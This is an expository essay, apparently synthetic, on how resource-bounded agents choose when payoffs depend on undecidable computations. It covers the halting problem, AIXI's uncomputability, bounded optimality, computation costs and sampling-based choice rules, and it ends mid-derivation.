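# Resource-bounded agents and programs that cannot be proved never to halt

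## Expected utility, halting programs and the question that joins them

A resource-bounded agent must choose with limited time, memory or number of computing steps, as every person and physical computer must. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has mostly described agents that work out the consequences of every option without using any of these resources, then take the best. Computability theory, which dates from the 1930s, sets limits on what any amount of computing can work out, and the best known limit concerns programs that never stop. Both subjects apply when something an agent cares about depends on the result of a computation. The agent may then have to act before the result arrives, without knowing whether one will arrive at all, and sometimes no proof available to it could answer that question.

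### Choosing by expected utility

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of o. Suppose an agent can take $5 in cash or a ticket that pays $10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, and suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility. The cash has expected utility 5. The ticket has 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so an agent that maximizes expected utility takes the ticket. At a probability of 0.5 it would be indifferent.

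*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment, describes most optimization as a search through a space of options for one that scores highly on a given function. The search is trivial in the example because the ticket's probability was given. Suppose the ticket instead pays $10 if a certain computer program ever stops running. The program's text already determines whether it stops, so no chance is involved in the ordinary sense. An agent that could work out the answer would value the ticket at exactly $10 or $0. An agent that cannot work it out still has to choose, and it should take the ticket only if it gives halting a probability above 0.5.

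### The halting problem

A program is a finite text of instructions, and one program can take the text of another as its input. A universal machine takes the text of any program, together with an input for it, and runs the program. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be one. Alan Turing described such machines in a 1936 paper, which also contains the argument behind the modern result that no program can solve the halting problem, the task of deciding, for any given program, whether it ever stops.

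1. Suppose there were a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly reports whether p stops on x.
2. Use H to write a program D. Given a program p, D asks H whether p stops when its input is p's own text. If H reports "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H reports "never stops", D stops at once.
3. Run D on its own text. If D stops, then H reported that it never stops. If D never stops, then H reported that it stops.
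4. H is wrong in both cases, so H does not exist.

The argument is called "diagonal" because of a table with programs listed down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top. D differs from every program at the cell where that program takes its own text as input, and these cells form the table's diagonal.

The proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people and machines routinely determine whether particular programs halt. For any finite collection of programs, there is a program that answers correctly for every one of them, because it could store the right answers in a table. For programs of n bits, the table needs about 2ⁿ entries, and nobody has a general way to fill them in. Stored information can therefore replace computation here if somebody already has the information.

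### What a run can show

If a program halts, running it for long enough proves that it does, but no finite run can show that a program never halts. A program that has run for a billion steps without halting might still halt on the next one.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A program can check these numbers in order and halt at the first counterexample. It halts if the conjecture is false and runs forever if it is true.

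Observation cannot show that a program never halts, but a proof sometimes can. A program whose only instruction is to repeat itself never halts, and a machine that returns to exactly the same internal state must cycle for ever. But such proofs cannot cover every case. One can list all the halting programs mechanically by running every program in parallel, a few steps at a time, and writing down each one that stops. If a second mechanical procedure could list all the non-halting programs, one could decide whether any program halts by running both procedures until the program appeared on one of the lists. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists. A formal theory with mechanically checkable proofs yields a mechanical list of the programs it proves never halt. If the theory proves only true claims about halting, this list leaves out some non-halting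 programs. Nonprovable non-halting means that a program never halts but a given formal theory cannot prove it.

In logic, a Π1 sentence is a claim that a checkable property holds for every number. "This program never halts" is a Π1 sentence because it means that for every number t, the program is still running after t steps, which can be checked for any given t. A single counterexample refutes a Π1 sentence, but checking finitely many cases is not enough to confirm it.

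A Π2 sentence has the form "for every number n there is a number m such that a checkable relation holds between n and m". "This program halts on every input" is a Π2 sentence because it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has halted. Running the program can neither prove nor refute this sentence. If the program is still running on some input after a billion steps, it may halt later, and if it has halted on a billion inputs, infinitely many remain untested.

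No program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, but one can give an answer that is correct from some point on. It prints "never halts", runs the program in question, and changes the answer to "halts" if the run ends, so the answer changes at most once. Mathematicians call a problem limit computable if a program can solve it in this way, revising its answer finitely often without ever having to announce that it has finished. The halting problem is therefore limit computable, although it is not computable. Whether a program halts on every input is not even limit computable. Limit computability helps the agent with the $10 ticket only a little, because the agent has no general way to tell whether the current answer is final.

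### Algorithmic information, the Solomonoff prior and AIXI

The same asymmetry reappears inside the standard formal definitions of information and of ideal prediction. The algorithmic information in an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. For a string x and a fixed universal machine V,

K(x) = min { |p| : V(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of the program p. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have complexity close to a million bits, since nothing much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it. A change of universal machine alters K by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

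K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, is not computable because we can't always tell whether a program will halt. For example, if we have a 500-bit program for x, we may not be able to tell whether a 400-bit program also prints it, because some 400-bit candidates are still running and may never finish. Running all shorter programs in parallel gives an estimate that never rises and reaches K(x) after finitely many drops. K is therefore limit computable, but again we can't tell in general when the estimate has reached its final value.

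Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a rule for prediction in the 1960s. Feed a universal machine with coin flips in place of a program, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. Written as a sum,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

taken over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out any program that merely extends a shorter one already in the sum. Short programs carry most of the weight, so the Solomonoff prior favours simple explanations. To predict the next bit, one compares M of the string followed by 1 with M of the string so far. The two possible continuations do not quite use up the probability of x, because some programs print x and then run on without ever printing another bit. M is for this reason a semimeasure, an assignment of probabilities that may total less than one. The missing part is the weight of computations that never give a next answer.

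AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, joins this prior to expected utility. At each step the agent sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every program q that could be its environment and agrees with the history so far, weights it by 2^(−|q|), and follows the plan π with the highest weighted reward:

π* = argmax Σ 2^(−|q|) · R(q, π),

where R(q, π) is the total reward up to some horizon when plan π meets environment q. Under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment, but, as *Embedded Agency* points out, AIXI itself is uncomputable. The environments are programs and the agent is something stronger than a program. The survey calls such agents "dualistic". They stand outside the world, are larger than it, and never have to reason about themselves.

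A resource-bounded agent, by contrast, is smaller than its environment and cannot store even one fully accurate model of it. It may also need to reason about its own program, and *Embedded Agency* uses a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill to show how badly this can go wrong. The agent knows its own source code and searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 0. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Surprisingly, such a proof exists. If the agent found one, it would take the $5, and the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" would be true only because the agent does not take the $10. A proof would therefore make its own conclusion true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if a theory proves that a sentence is true if provable, then it also proves the sentence. An agent that searches for long enough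 therefore finds the proof and always takes the $5.

Extra computing makes this agent worse. An agent that instead acts on the first proof it finds, searching the shortest proofs first, takes the $10 in the simple case. But the misleading proofs can be short too, and they may come first when the environment is harder to predict. The expected utility formula assumes that the agent already has a function from its actions to their results. An agent inside the environment must work that function out, and neither unlimited computing nor a proof search guarantees that it gets the right one.

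### The exchange on LessWrong

An argument in the comments on LessWrong, a forum devoted to rationality and AI, connected resource-bounded choice with programs that cannot be proved never to halt. The comments were on a post about a different subject, *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* by Gooen and Shovelain, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015. In it, they modelled the risk that research on "friendly" AI, meaning AI with values that humans would favour, reveals too much about how to build general AI of any kind.

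A commenter with the username jessicat saw that research differently, as an attempt to reduce the problem of friendliness to a problem of capability. Researchers would first find a solution that would work given a hypercomputer, a machine that can do what no Turing machine can, and then look for a version that relies only on what real AI systems could do. Jessicat took this to be the point of many of the "unbounded solutions" that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was studying. It seemed premature to impose limits on computing at first, because nobody knew how an AI should model its operator so as to infer the operator's values from behaviour, even given a black box that performed any induction perfectly.

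Another commenter objected that anyone who starts by assuming a hypercomputer will "mostly derive paradox theorems and contradictions". When a reader asked why a hypercomputer should be contradictory, the defence was mainly physical. Nature would have to contain a device that decides halting, then presumably a stronger device for programs that use the first one, and so on. The reader replied, correctly, that physical impossibility is not logical contradiction. Mathematicians reason consistently about machines with a halting oracle, an imagined component that answers every halting question about ordinary programs. The diagonal proof then applies one level up, to programs that use the oracle. The objection is stronger as a practical complaint, because results that begin with an undecidable ingredient tend to require a still stronger oracle and give little guidance on what a machine without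 any oracle should do.

Jessicat answered that the algorithms were meant to be limits of bounded ones, so that a very powerful ordinary computer could approximate them. The examples were Solomonoff induction, optimizing an arbitrary function, evaluating an arbitrary probabilistic program, finding a proof of a statement if one exists, and solving an infinite system of equations that is guaranteed to have a solution. This condition still admits the halting problem, because the rule "answer 'never halts' until the program halts" is a bounded procedure at every moment and its limit is a complete solution. Approximation in the limit guarantees the right answer after enough computing, but it gives no computable bound on how much is enough. A proof search that must also report when no proof exists has the same defect.

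The objector argued that a theory should instead begin with strictly finite computing power and take limits only at the last step, because paradoxes often come from taking them too early. On this view, AIXI was "cheating by assuming unbounded computational power", and even its time-limited version, AIXItl, was optimal only if one ignored an astronomical overhead. Another argument for this approach was that models of thinking under limited resources explain facts about real minds that would count as irrational under unbounded models.

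Jessicat models limited choice with an agent that takes better actions with higher probability but does not always take the best. A rationality parameter α sets how strongly the agent favours actions with high expected utility, and a higher α may require more computing. In one of jessicat's examples, a coin flip decides whether a hard logical puzzle has a solution, and an agent then sees the puzzle and must guess whether it does. The text of the puzzle determines the answer, but 50% may still be the best estimate available to an agent that is bad at such puzzles, because with limited computing it can extract almost nothing from the text. The ticket that pays if a program halts puts an agent in much the same position, except that a solver could in principle settle the puzzle by trying every candidate solution.

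The objector addressed that difference in the comments on Gooen and Shovelain's post, proposing to find a theory of how to trade finite amounts of computing time for finite amounts of algorithmic information. An agent would assign probabilities to the possible results of a computation, including ⊥ ("bottom"), the case in which no result ever comes. More computing would make the agent more certain of the results. If the probability on ⊥ grew over time, the agent would be coming to believe that the computation never halts. Jessicat asked whether ⊥ was there to cover theories that are inconsistent without the agent knowing it. The objector replied that it was meant for computations in general. An environment rich enough to run any program may contain some that never halt but can't be proved never to halt, so a realistic agent needs a "resource-rational way to handle nonprovable nonhalting".

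This was a research proposal, not a theorem. The objector described the structure as "currently in my imagination", and later credited the mathematician Cristian Calude with earlier results on programs that have already run for a long time. The thread also did not specify what kind of information the trade would involve. One candidate is new axioms, since a stronger theory proves more programs non-halting. Another is the digits of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a program made of random bits halts on a fixed universal machine in which no valid program extends another. A comment in the thread equated infinitely many bits of algorithmic information with a halting oracle. This is correct for the complete digits of Ω but not for information in general, since an endless record of coin flips has unlimited algorithmic information but almost surely does not solve the halting problem. A rate of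 exchange would therefore have to depend on which facts the bits encode, as well as on the number of bits.

Assigning a probability to ⊥ requires a separate assumption about how long halting programs tend to run. A million steps without a result are evidence of non-halting only to an agent that has such an assumption. An agent that expects most halting programs to stop within a thousand steps will soon prefer the $5 to the ticket, while one that expects them to run for trillions of steps will have learned almost nothing from a million.

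## Why the best action cannot always be computed

An agent can fail to find the action with the highest expected utility because no program finds it in every case, because the search takes too long, or because the agent cannot tell how much searching is worthwhile. A faster computer shortens the search, but it does not help an agent whose payoff depends on an undecidable question.

### Bets on halting

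Suppose an agent wins a prize if it correctly says whether a given program halts. An agent that always chose the better answer would be right about every program, so it would solve the halting problem. *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that any decision theory that runs on a computer must choose badly in some cases. For any agent that runs as a program and always answers, the diagonal argument shows how to construct a program that it gets wrong.

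This conclusion depends on a strict reading of "rational". An agent that gives halting a probability of 0.6 and bets accordingly maximizes expected utility by its own probabilities, without an oracle. Only an agent whose probabilities reflect every mathematical fact would win every bet. Standard decision theory assumes such an agent, because it requires every logical truth to have probability 1.

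A commenter on the post preferred to require only that an ideal agent be limit computable. Leike and Hutter had already adopted this requirement in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), because an ordinary machine cannot even approximate anything that is not limit computable. They then asked whether AIXI, which plans against a weighted mixture of all the programs that could be its environment, meets the requirement.

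AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine supplies the weights. If a program computed AIXI's policy, a second program could simulate that policy and serve as an environment. This environment gives no reward while the agent acts as simulated, and a reward of 1 at every step after the first departure. The mixture gives this environment some fixed weight w above zero, so departing always has an expected value of at least w. AIXI never departs from its own policy, so it receives no reward, and the expected value of continuing eventually falls below w. Departing is then the better choice, which contradicts the assumption that the policy was optimal.

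Leike and Hutter also measured how far from computable the problem is. Their environments are semicomputable, so a program can approximate their probabilities from below, but there may be no way to compute how close the approximations are. In some of these environments, finding an optimal policy is Π2-hard. A method for finding one would decide every Π2 sentence, including "this program halts on every input", so it could not be limit computable.

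Finding an ε-optimal policy, one whose value is always less than ε below the best, is still undecidable in general. The proof uses a version of the halting bet. One action gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives a reward of 1 if a certain program halts, but if the program never halts, the environment stops producing observations and rewards. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that gives this environment a large weight, so that the wrong action lowers the value by at least 1/8, on a scale where the highest possible value is 1. Since this loss is larger than 1/9, an agent within 1/9 of the best must choose correctly, and its choices therefore decide the halting problem.

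The results showing that AIXI is harder than merely "not computable" hold for specially constructed universal machines. On one of these machines, Hutter's original version of AIXI with an unlimited future is not even limit computable. Leike and Hutter trace the difficulty to ties between actions and to the way the original definition treats futures that end.

### Ties and endless futures

An agent that knows two actions are tied can take either, but it may be unable to find out that they are tied. Suppose one ticket pays 2^(−s) dollars if program P halts at step s, and another pays 2^(−t) dollars if program Q halts at step t. The better ticket is the one whose program halts first, so an agent can find it by running both programs side by side until one halts. If neither ever halts, both tickets are worthless, and the agent will wait forever. No program that always finishes can pick a best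 ticket for every pair P and Q.

An agent that only has to come within $0.001 of the best needs only ten steps. If neither program has halted by then, both tickets are worth less than $0.001 and the agent can take either. Allowing this small error works here because late halting pays almost nothing, whereas in the bet with a stake of 1/8 it pays as much as early halting.

For Leike and Hutter's agents, finding a nearly optimal action is one level lower in the arithmetical hierarchy than finding an exactly optimal one. The hierarchy classifies problems by how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate in their definitions. Accepting a nearly optimal action loses little, because the allowed error can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

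The other difficulty comes from the value function, the formula that gives the worth of a policy. Hutter's original formula for an unlimited future counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Leike and Hutter illustrate the effect with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward, and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original formula assigns the second action a higher value, although the first has the higher expected reward. The formula is also hard to compute, because "this environment never ends" is a Π2 sentence, meaning that for every step, the next observation appears after some finite amount of computing.

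Leike and Hutter's replacement, the recursive value function, weights each reward by the probability of receiving it, regardless of what happens afterwards. Because rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can then only add to the total. With this function, some ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable for every universal machine, even with an unlimited future. The exactly optimal version must still break ties, and they place it one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

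An ε-optimal policy is fully computable if the agent knows the environment, the environment is certain to keep producing observations, and the discount rate is computable. Later rewards count for less, so the agent can ignore everything beyond some finite horizon. The obstacle to near-optimal choice in these results therefore comes from environments that may stop producing observations without warning.

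### Answers that arrive too late

A chess program that searches the whole game tree will always halt, because the tree is finite, and it will find the best move. But as Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the search may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so the program would lose on time. They call such a program "calculatively rational" because it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started computing. They distinguish computable behaviour, which some program eventually produces, from feasible behaviour, which some program on a given machine produces at the right moment. Perfect rationality is usually not feasible, because the next observation arrives before the machine has worked out the best response to the last one.

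Their alternative, bounded optimality, ranks whole programs instead of single actions. Let M be a machine, L_M the finite set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of possible environments with a probability for each. Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility of everything that happens when program l runs on M in these environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over the programs l in L_M.

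The environment keeps changing while the program computes, so V already includes the effect of delay. Since L_M is finite, at least one program has the highest value. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits and can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. Most of them do not play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions.

Russell and Subramanian could not identify the best chess program, so they proved results for simpler agents. Each agent has a fixed set of decision procedures, and each procedure has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from the action it selects. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time reduces the reward by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single procedure for which quality minus c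 times running time is highest.

When the deadline is unknown, running several procedures in sequence may be better than running one alone. Suppose three procedures with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 need 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure has lower quality but is worth more, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the 2-second procedure first and then the 5-second one is also worth 0.25. The 2-second procedure provides an answer if the deadline falls before the 5-second one finishes, and in this example that gain exactly offsets the loss from starting the 5-second one later.

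Russell and Subramanian's main illustration was a simulated mail sorter, in which having a fallback did improve performance. The machine reads the postal code on each letter and must choose a bin by the time the next letter arrives. The simulation had 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds and an assumed accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t) after t seconds. Russell and Subramanian compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network, allowing both to reject a letter when no network had finished. At the most productive arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence produced about 7% more utility per second. It also coped better when arrival times varied more. The 7% figure depends on the assumed accuracy curve and was not measured on a real sorter, but it does show that the choice of program can matter when the hardware stays the same.

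### Deciding how long to deliberate

The designer of the mail sorter fixed the order of the networks beforehand. An agent without such a designer would have to decide for itself whether further thinking is worthwhile. In decision theory the value of information is the amount by which a piece of information raises the expected utility of the agent's best choice. The value of a computation c applies the same idea to thinking:

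VOC(c) = E[ max EU(a | result of c) ] − max EU(a) − cost(c),

where each maximum runs over the available actions a. Suppose an agent can have $5 in cash or a ticket that pays $10 if a certain large number is prime, and gives "prime" a probability of 0.6. Without further thought it takes the ticket, worth $6. A test that settles the matter would let it take the ticket if the number is prime and the cash if not, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = $8. The test is worth running if it costs less than $2. A computation that could not change the agent's choice has no value even if it costs nothing else to run, so its VOC is at most zero.

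To use the formula, the agent needs to know how likely each result is and how long the test will take. Estimating these takes further computation, which may or may not be worth doing. Deciding whether to make that estimate requires another estimate, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good described a "type II" rationality that takes into account the time and computation used in deliberation. On Russell and Subramanian's reading, a type II agent carries out the best possible combination of deliberation and action for each decision. They object that finding this combination may be harder than the original problem. Herbert Simon's satisficing agents stop as soon as a solution reaches an "aspiration level". This avoids the estimate at each step, but someone has to set the level beforehand.

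The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a different problem with treating deliberation as one more option. An agent can go left, go right, or calculate first and then follow the result. Calculating leads to one of the same two actions, so its expected utility is a weighted average of theirs, minus the utility lost by calculating. If left is worth 6, right is worth 5 and calculating loses 1, calculating first is worth between 4 and 5. It can never be the best option, so it would always be irrational to calculate.

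His derivation gives the state of the world the same probabilities whatever the result of the calculation. This suits an agent that has all the relevant probabilities and utilities and only needs to combine them. With the primality ticket, the result of the test changes the probability of "prime", so calculating can be worthwhile. One of Schwarz's replies separates acts, such as going left, from processes, such as calculating, which are ways of deciding between acts. The agent's methods would then be compared with other methods, as programs are in Russell and Subramanian's definition.

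Bounded optimality stops the regress because it does not require the agent to justify its own deliberation. A program may estimate the value of further thinking, use a fixed rule of thumb or not deliberate at all. Whatever it does takes time on the same machine, and V reflects the consequences, so a program that spends too long deciding how long to think scores badly.

### Charging for computation

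Another way to compare programs is to put a price on computing. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe an agent that chooses a Turing machine M instead of an action. The expected utility of M is

EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where t is the input, s is the state of the world, O is M's output and C is its "complexity". C may stand for running time, memory, the size of the program or even the difficulty of thinking of it.

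In one of their examples, the agent must say whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. A correct answer pays 10, saying "pass" pays 1, and using a machine that needs more than 2²⁰ steps subtracts 10. Suppose the agent is sure that a machine M answers correctly but thinks it has only a 2/3 chance of finishing in time. Then using M is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0, or about 6.7, which is better than passing. If the chance of finishing in time were below 1/10, the agent should pass.

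Whether a number is prime and how long a program runs on a given input are mathematical facts. An agent that is unsure of them must assign some probability to impossible states of the world, such as one in which a composite number is prime. Halpern and Pass allow such states in their model. An agent betting on whether a program halts needs them too, because the program's text makes one of the two answers impossible. In their model C is always finite, so it cannot be the running time of a machine that never halts, but it can be a fixed penalty for missing a deadline.

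Counting computation against an agent's utility also explains behaviour that would look irrational if thinking used no resources. Halpern and Pass consider an agent that guesses a hidden bit from a series of signals, each correct with the same probability above 1/2, and loses a little utility for every signal it reads. Suppose each signal is right 60% of the time, a correct guess is worth 1 and reading a signal subtracts 0.02. Among plans that read a fixed number of signals, reading three is best. The majority is then right 64.8% of the time, which gives a net utility of 0.588. Reading five raises the accuracy to 68.3% but lowers the net utility to 0.583. The agent therefore ignores every signal after the third, much as people often give too much weight to first impressions.

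In a related example from Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), an agent is asked whether a random odd number is prime. It receives $2 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and receives $1 for declining to answer. Halpern and Pass expect most people to decline once the number is long enough. But a program that always answers "composite", without any calculation, eventually does better than either testing or declining. Primes become rarer as numbers get longer, and beyond about 2,900 bits fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, so this program earns more than $1 on average. An agent can pick it only by choosing among programs, rather than just deciding whether to run the full test.

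Halpern and Pass stop the regress by assuming that the agent knows how the machines behave, either from enough experience or from theoretical analysis. They do not penalize the agent for working out which machine is best. A modeller can add a penalty for searching for a better machine, which gives the agent a reason to keep the one it has. But the agent must then know this penalty, and the model does not penalize it for acquiring that knowledge.

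### Finding the best program

One objection to both approaches is that they replace a hard problem with a harder one. An agent that cannot find the best chess move in three minutes is unlikely to find the best of 2^(2²⁶) programs. The objection would be decisive if the agent had to search for the best program before every move.

The agent does not have to find the bounded-optimal program itself. A program can be bounded-optimal for a given machine whether a designer proved that it is, a learning process found it by chance or somebody guessed it. The search can also run once, before the program is in use, on a larger machine and with more time. The computation it takes is then spread over every decision the program makes.

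Russell and Subramanian show that the search is manageable for agents built from ready-made procedures. At least one optimal sequence runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, so only sequences in that order need to be considered. With 40 procedures, there are still 2⁴⁰ of these, about a trillion. Their algorithm avoids checking each one by filling in a table with the best value of any sequence that ends with a given procedure at a given time. For running times of 1 to 40 seconds, this takes on the order of a million steps. They also prove that if a learning process comes close to the best procedures and estimates their qualities accurately, the resulting agent is almost as good as the bounded-optimal one.

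They concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve among larger classes of programs, and offer a weaker standard. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. One way to meet this standard without knowing the deadline is to run the program that is best for a 1-second deadline, then the one that is best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. The runs up to and including the one needed take less than four times the available time in total, so a machine four times faster can finish them in time.

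These replies are weaker for a decision that an agent faces only once, because no later decisions can benefit from the search. Ranking programs can even become trivial in such a case. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) note in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* that if the agent chooses a machine after seeing the number, the optimal machine is clearly either the one that prints "prime" and halts or the one that prints "not prime" and halts, but the agent does not know which. To represent this uncertainty, Halpern and colleagues again need probabilities over impossible states, which the agent must somehow obtain.

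Searching in advance does not remove the halting problem either. An 8-megabyte program that bets on whether other programs halt could use half of its memory to store the answer for every program of up to 24 bits, but its designer would have no general method for finding those answers.

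## Choosing an action with a limited number of samples

An agent that cannot check every action can still draw a few at random and keep a good one. The random choice rule that jessicat used on LessWrong describes an agent of this kind. It gives each action a the probability

P(a) = p(a) · exp(α · EU(a)) / Z,

where p(a) is the agent's prior, the probability of a before any deliberation, EU(a) is the action's expected utility and α is the rationality parameter. The number Z = Σ p(a) · exp(α · EU(a)) makes the probabilities add up to one. At α = 0 the agent simply follows its prior, and as α grows the probability moves towards the best actions. If two actions have the same prior and one is worth 0.1 more, an agent with α = 10 picks it about 2.7 times as often as the other.

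The rule is much older than the LessWrong thread. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) trace rules of this type to work by Luce in 1959, and note that McFadden derived one in 1974 from an agent that always takes the action that looks best but misjudges each utility by a random error with a particular distribution. They interpret the randomness as the result of a search that stops early.

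Near-ties cause less trouble under this rule than for an agent that must find the exact maximum. If the agent's estimate of each expected utility is off by at most ε, each choice probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2αε). For α = 10 and ε = 0.001, that factor is about 1.02, so the agent never has to determine which of two nearly equal actions is better.

### Rejection sampling

Computing Z would mean evaluating every action. Rejection sampling follows the rule exactly without computing it:

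1. Draw an action a from the prior p.
2. Accept it with probability exp(α(EU(a) − U_max)), where U_max is the expected utility of the best action.
3. If the action fails, return to step 1.

A given draw produces action a and accepts it with probability p(a) · exp(α · EU(a)) / exp(α · U_max). This is proportional to P(a), as the rule requires. Summed over all actions, the chance that a draw ends the search is Z / exp(α · U_max). The draws are independent, so the expected number of draws is

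N = exp(α · U_max) / Z.

N also limits how far the agent can move from its prior. The information gained over the prior, called the relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is D = Σ P(a) · log₂(P(a)/p(a)) bits. For every action, P(a)/p(a) equals exp(α · EU(a))/Z, which is at most exp(α · U_max)/Z, which is N. Each logarithm is therefore at most log₂ N, and so is their weighted average, D. The gap between log₂ N and D is α/ln 2 times the amount by which the agent's average result falls short of U_max.

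Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0.

| α | Expected draws | Chance of the best action | Information gained | log₂ of expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0 bits | 0 |
| 5 | 129 | 13% | 0.73 bits | 7.0 |
| 10 | 957 | 96% | 9.3 bits | 9.9 |

The number of draws varies a lot around its average. At α = 5, an agent that wants to be 99% sure of accepting an action by a deadline must allow for 594 draws. Ortega and colleagues point out that the agent can make these draws in parallel, because accepting one action does not require comparing it with the others.

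The agent also needs a value for U_max before it starts. A guess that is too high still gives the right probabilities but increases the number of draws. At α = 5, setting U_max to 2 when the best action has utility 1 takes 148 times as many draws. If the guess is too low, the agent accepts any action it draws with utility above the guess, so the rule no longer favours the best of those actions.

With only 1,000 actions, rejection sampling is a poor search method. An agent that checks the actions in random order, without repeats, and stops at the one worth 1 needs about 500 checks on average and always finds it. At α = 10, rejection sampling takes nearly twice as many draws and fails 4% of the time, because it can draw the same worthless action repeatedly.

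Sampling looks better when there are many options and a fair number of them are good. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. As α increased, the number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion, while the average utility rose ever more slowly. By the formula for N, an agent with α = 10 needs about 19 draws here and gets an average utility of 0.89. Splitting each option into several equally good ones would not change either figure. With the same α, an agent needed 957 draws in the example with one good action, so α alone does not determine how much computing an agent does.

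The number of draws also depends on the prior. If a hint raises the best action's prior from 0.1% to 10%, then at α = 10 the agent needs 10 draws instead of 957, and it picks the best action more than 99.9% of the time. Each bit of such a hint roughly halves the number of draws, the same factor of two per bit as in program search. If a misleading prior gives the best action one chance in a million, the agent makes about 21,600 draws and still picks that action only 2% of the time.

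### When the agent can only sample outcomes

Rejection sampling assumes that the agent can calculate EU(a) for any action it draws, but often it can only simulate possible outcomes. If it draws an action, simulates one outcome x and gives the pair the weight exp(U(x)), taking α = 1 for simplicity, the action's average weight is E[exp(U)]. This can be much larger than exp(E[U]), the weight the action should have.

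A sure utility of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2 have the same expected utility. The sure option gets a weight of e, about 2.72, and the gamble gets (e⁰ + e²)/2, about 4.19, so with equal priors the agent takes the gamble 61% of the time. Jessicat described this fault as wishful thinking.

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, explain the effect by giving outcomes their own parameter μ, separate from the α for actions. The agent then values a gamble at (1/μ) · ln E[exp(μU)], which for small μ is about E[U] + (μ/2) · Var(U). It values the gamble at 1.43 when μ = 1, as if the environment's move were its own, and at 0.57 when μ = −1, as if the environment were an opponent. The value approaches 1 only as μ approaches 0, so a risk-neutral agent needs a positive α for its actions and a μ of zero for the outcomes.

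Averaging several simulated utilities before taking the exponential reduces the bias. With ten outcomes per action, the agent takes the gamble 51% of the time. Some bias remains for any fixed number of outcomes.

Jessicat's solution was to make the number of outcomes random:

1. Draw an action a from the prior.
2. Draw a number n from the Poisson distribution with mean 1, which gives n the probability e⁻¹/n!.
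3. Simulate n independent outcomes of a and multiply their utilities together. The product is the weight, and it counts as 1 if n = 0.

Because the outcomes are independent, the product of n utilities has the expected value EU(a)ⁿ. Averaging over n gives

Σ (e⁻¹/n!) · EU(a)ⁿ = e⁻¹ · exp(EU(a)),

since Σ EU(a)ⁿ/n! is the power series of the exponential function. The factor e⁻¹ is the same for every action and cancels, so the sure 1 and the gamble get equal weight. A Poisson mean of α gives exp(α · EU(a)) in the same way.

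The utilities must not be negative, or the product could be a negative weight. The agent can avoid this by adding a constant to all of them, which multiplies every action's average weight by the same factor. If it also scales them to lie between 0 and 1, it can use the product as a probability of acceptance. It then accepts an action a with probability exp(α(EU(a) − 1)), the same as in rejection sampling with U_max set to 1, but without computing an expected utility. This takes about α simulated outcomes per action, or fewer if the agent stops at the first failure.

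### The free-energy derivation

Jessicat took the exponential rule as given. Ortega and colleagues derive it from assumptions about search. In their model, an agent draws points at random from a set B until it hits a smaller target set A inside B, which takes 1/Pr(A|B) draws on average. They look for a measure C(A|B) of how hard the target is to find, and impose three conditions:

- C depends continuously on the probability Pr(A|B) and on nothing else.
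- Less probable targets are harder to find.
- Narrowing the search from a large set to a smaller one, and from there to the target, is as hard in total as going straight to the target.

The probabilities of successive steps multiply, so the last condition requires a function with f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Only a logarithm satisfies all three conditions:

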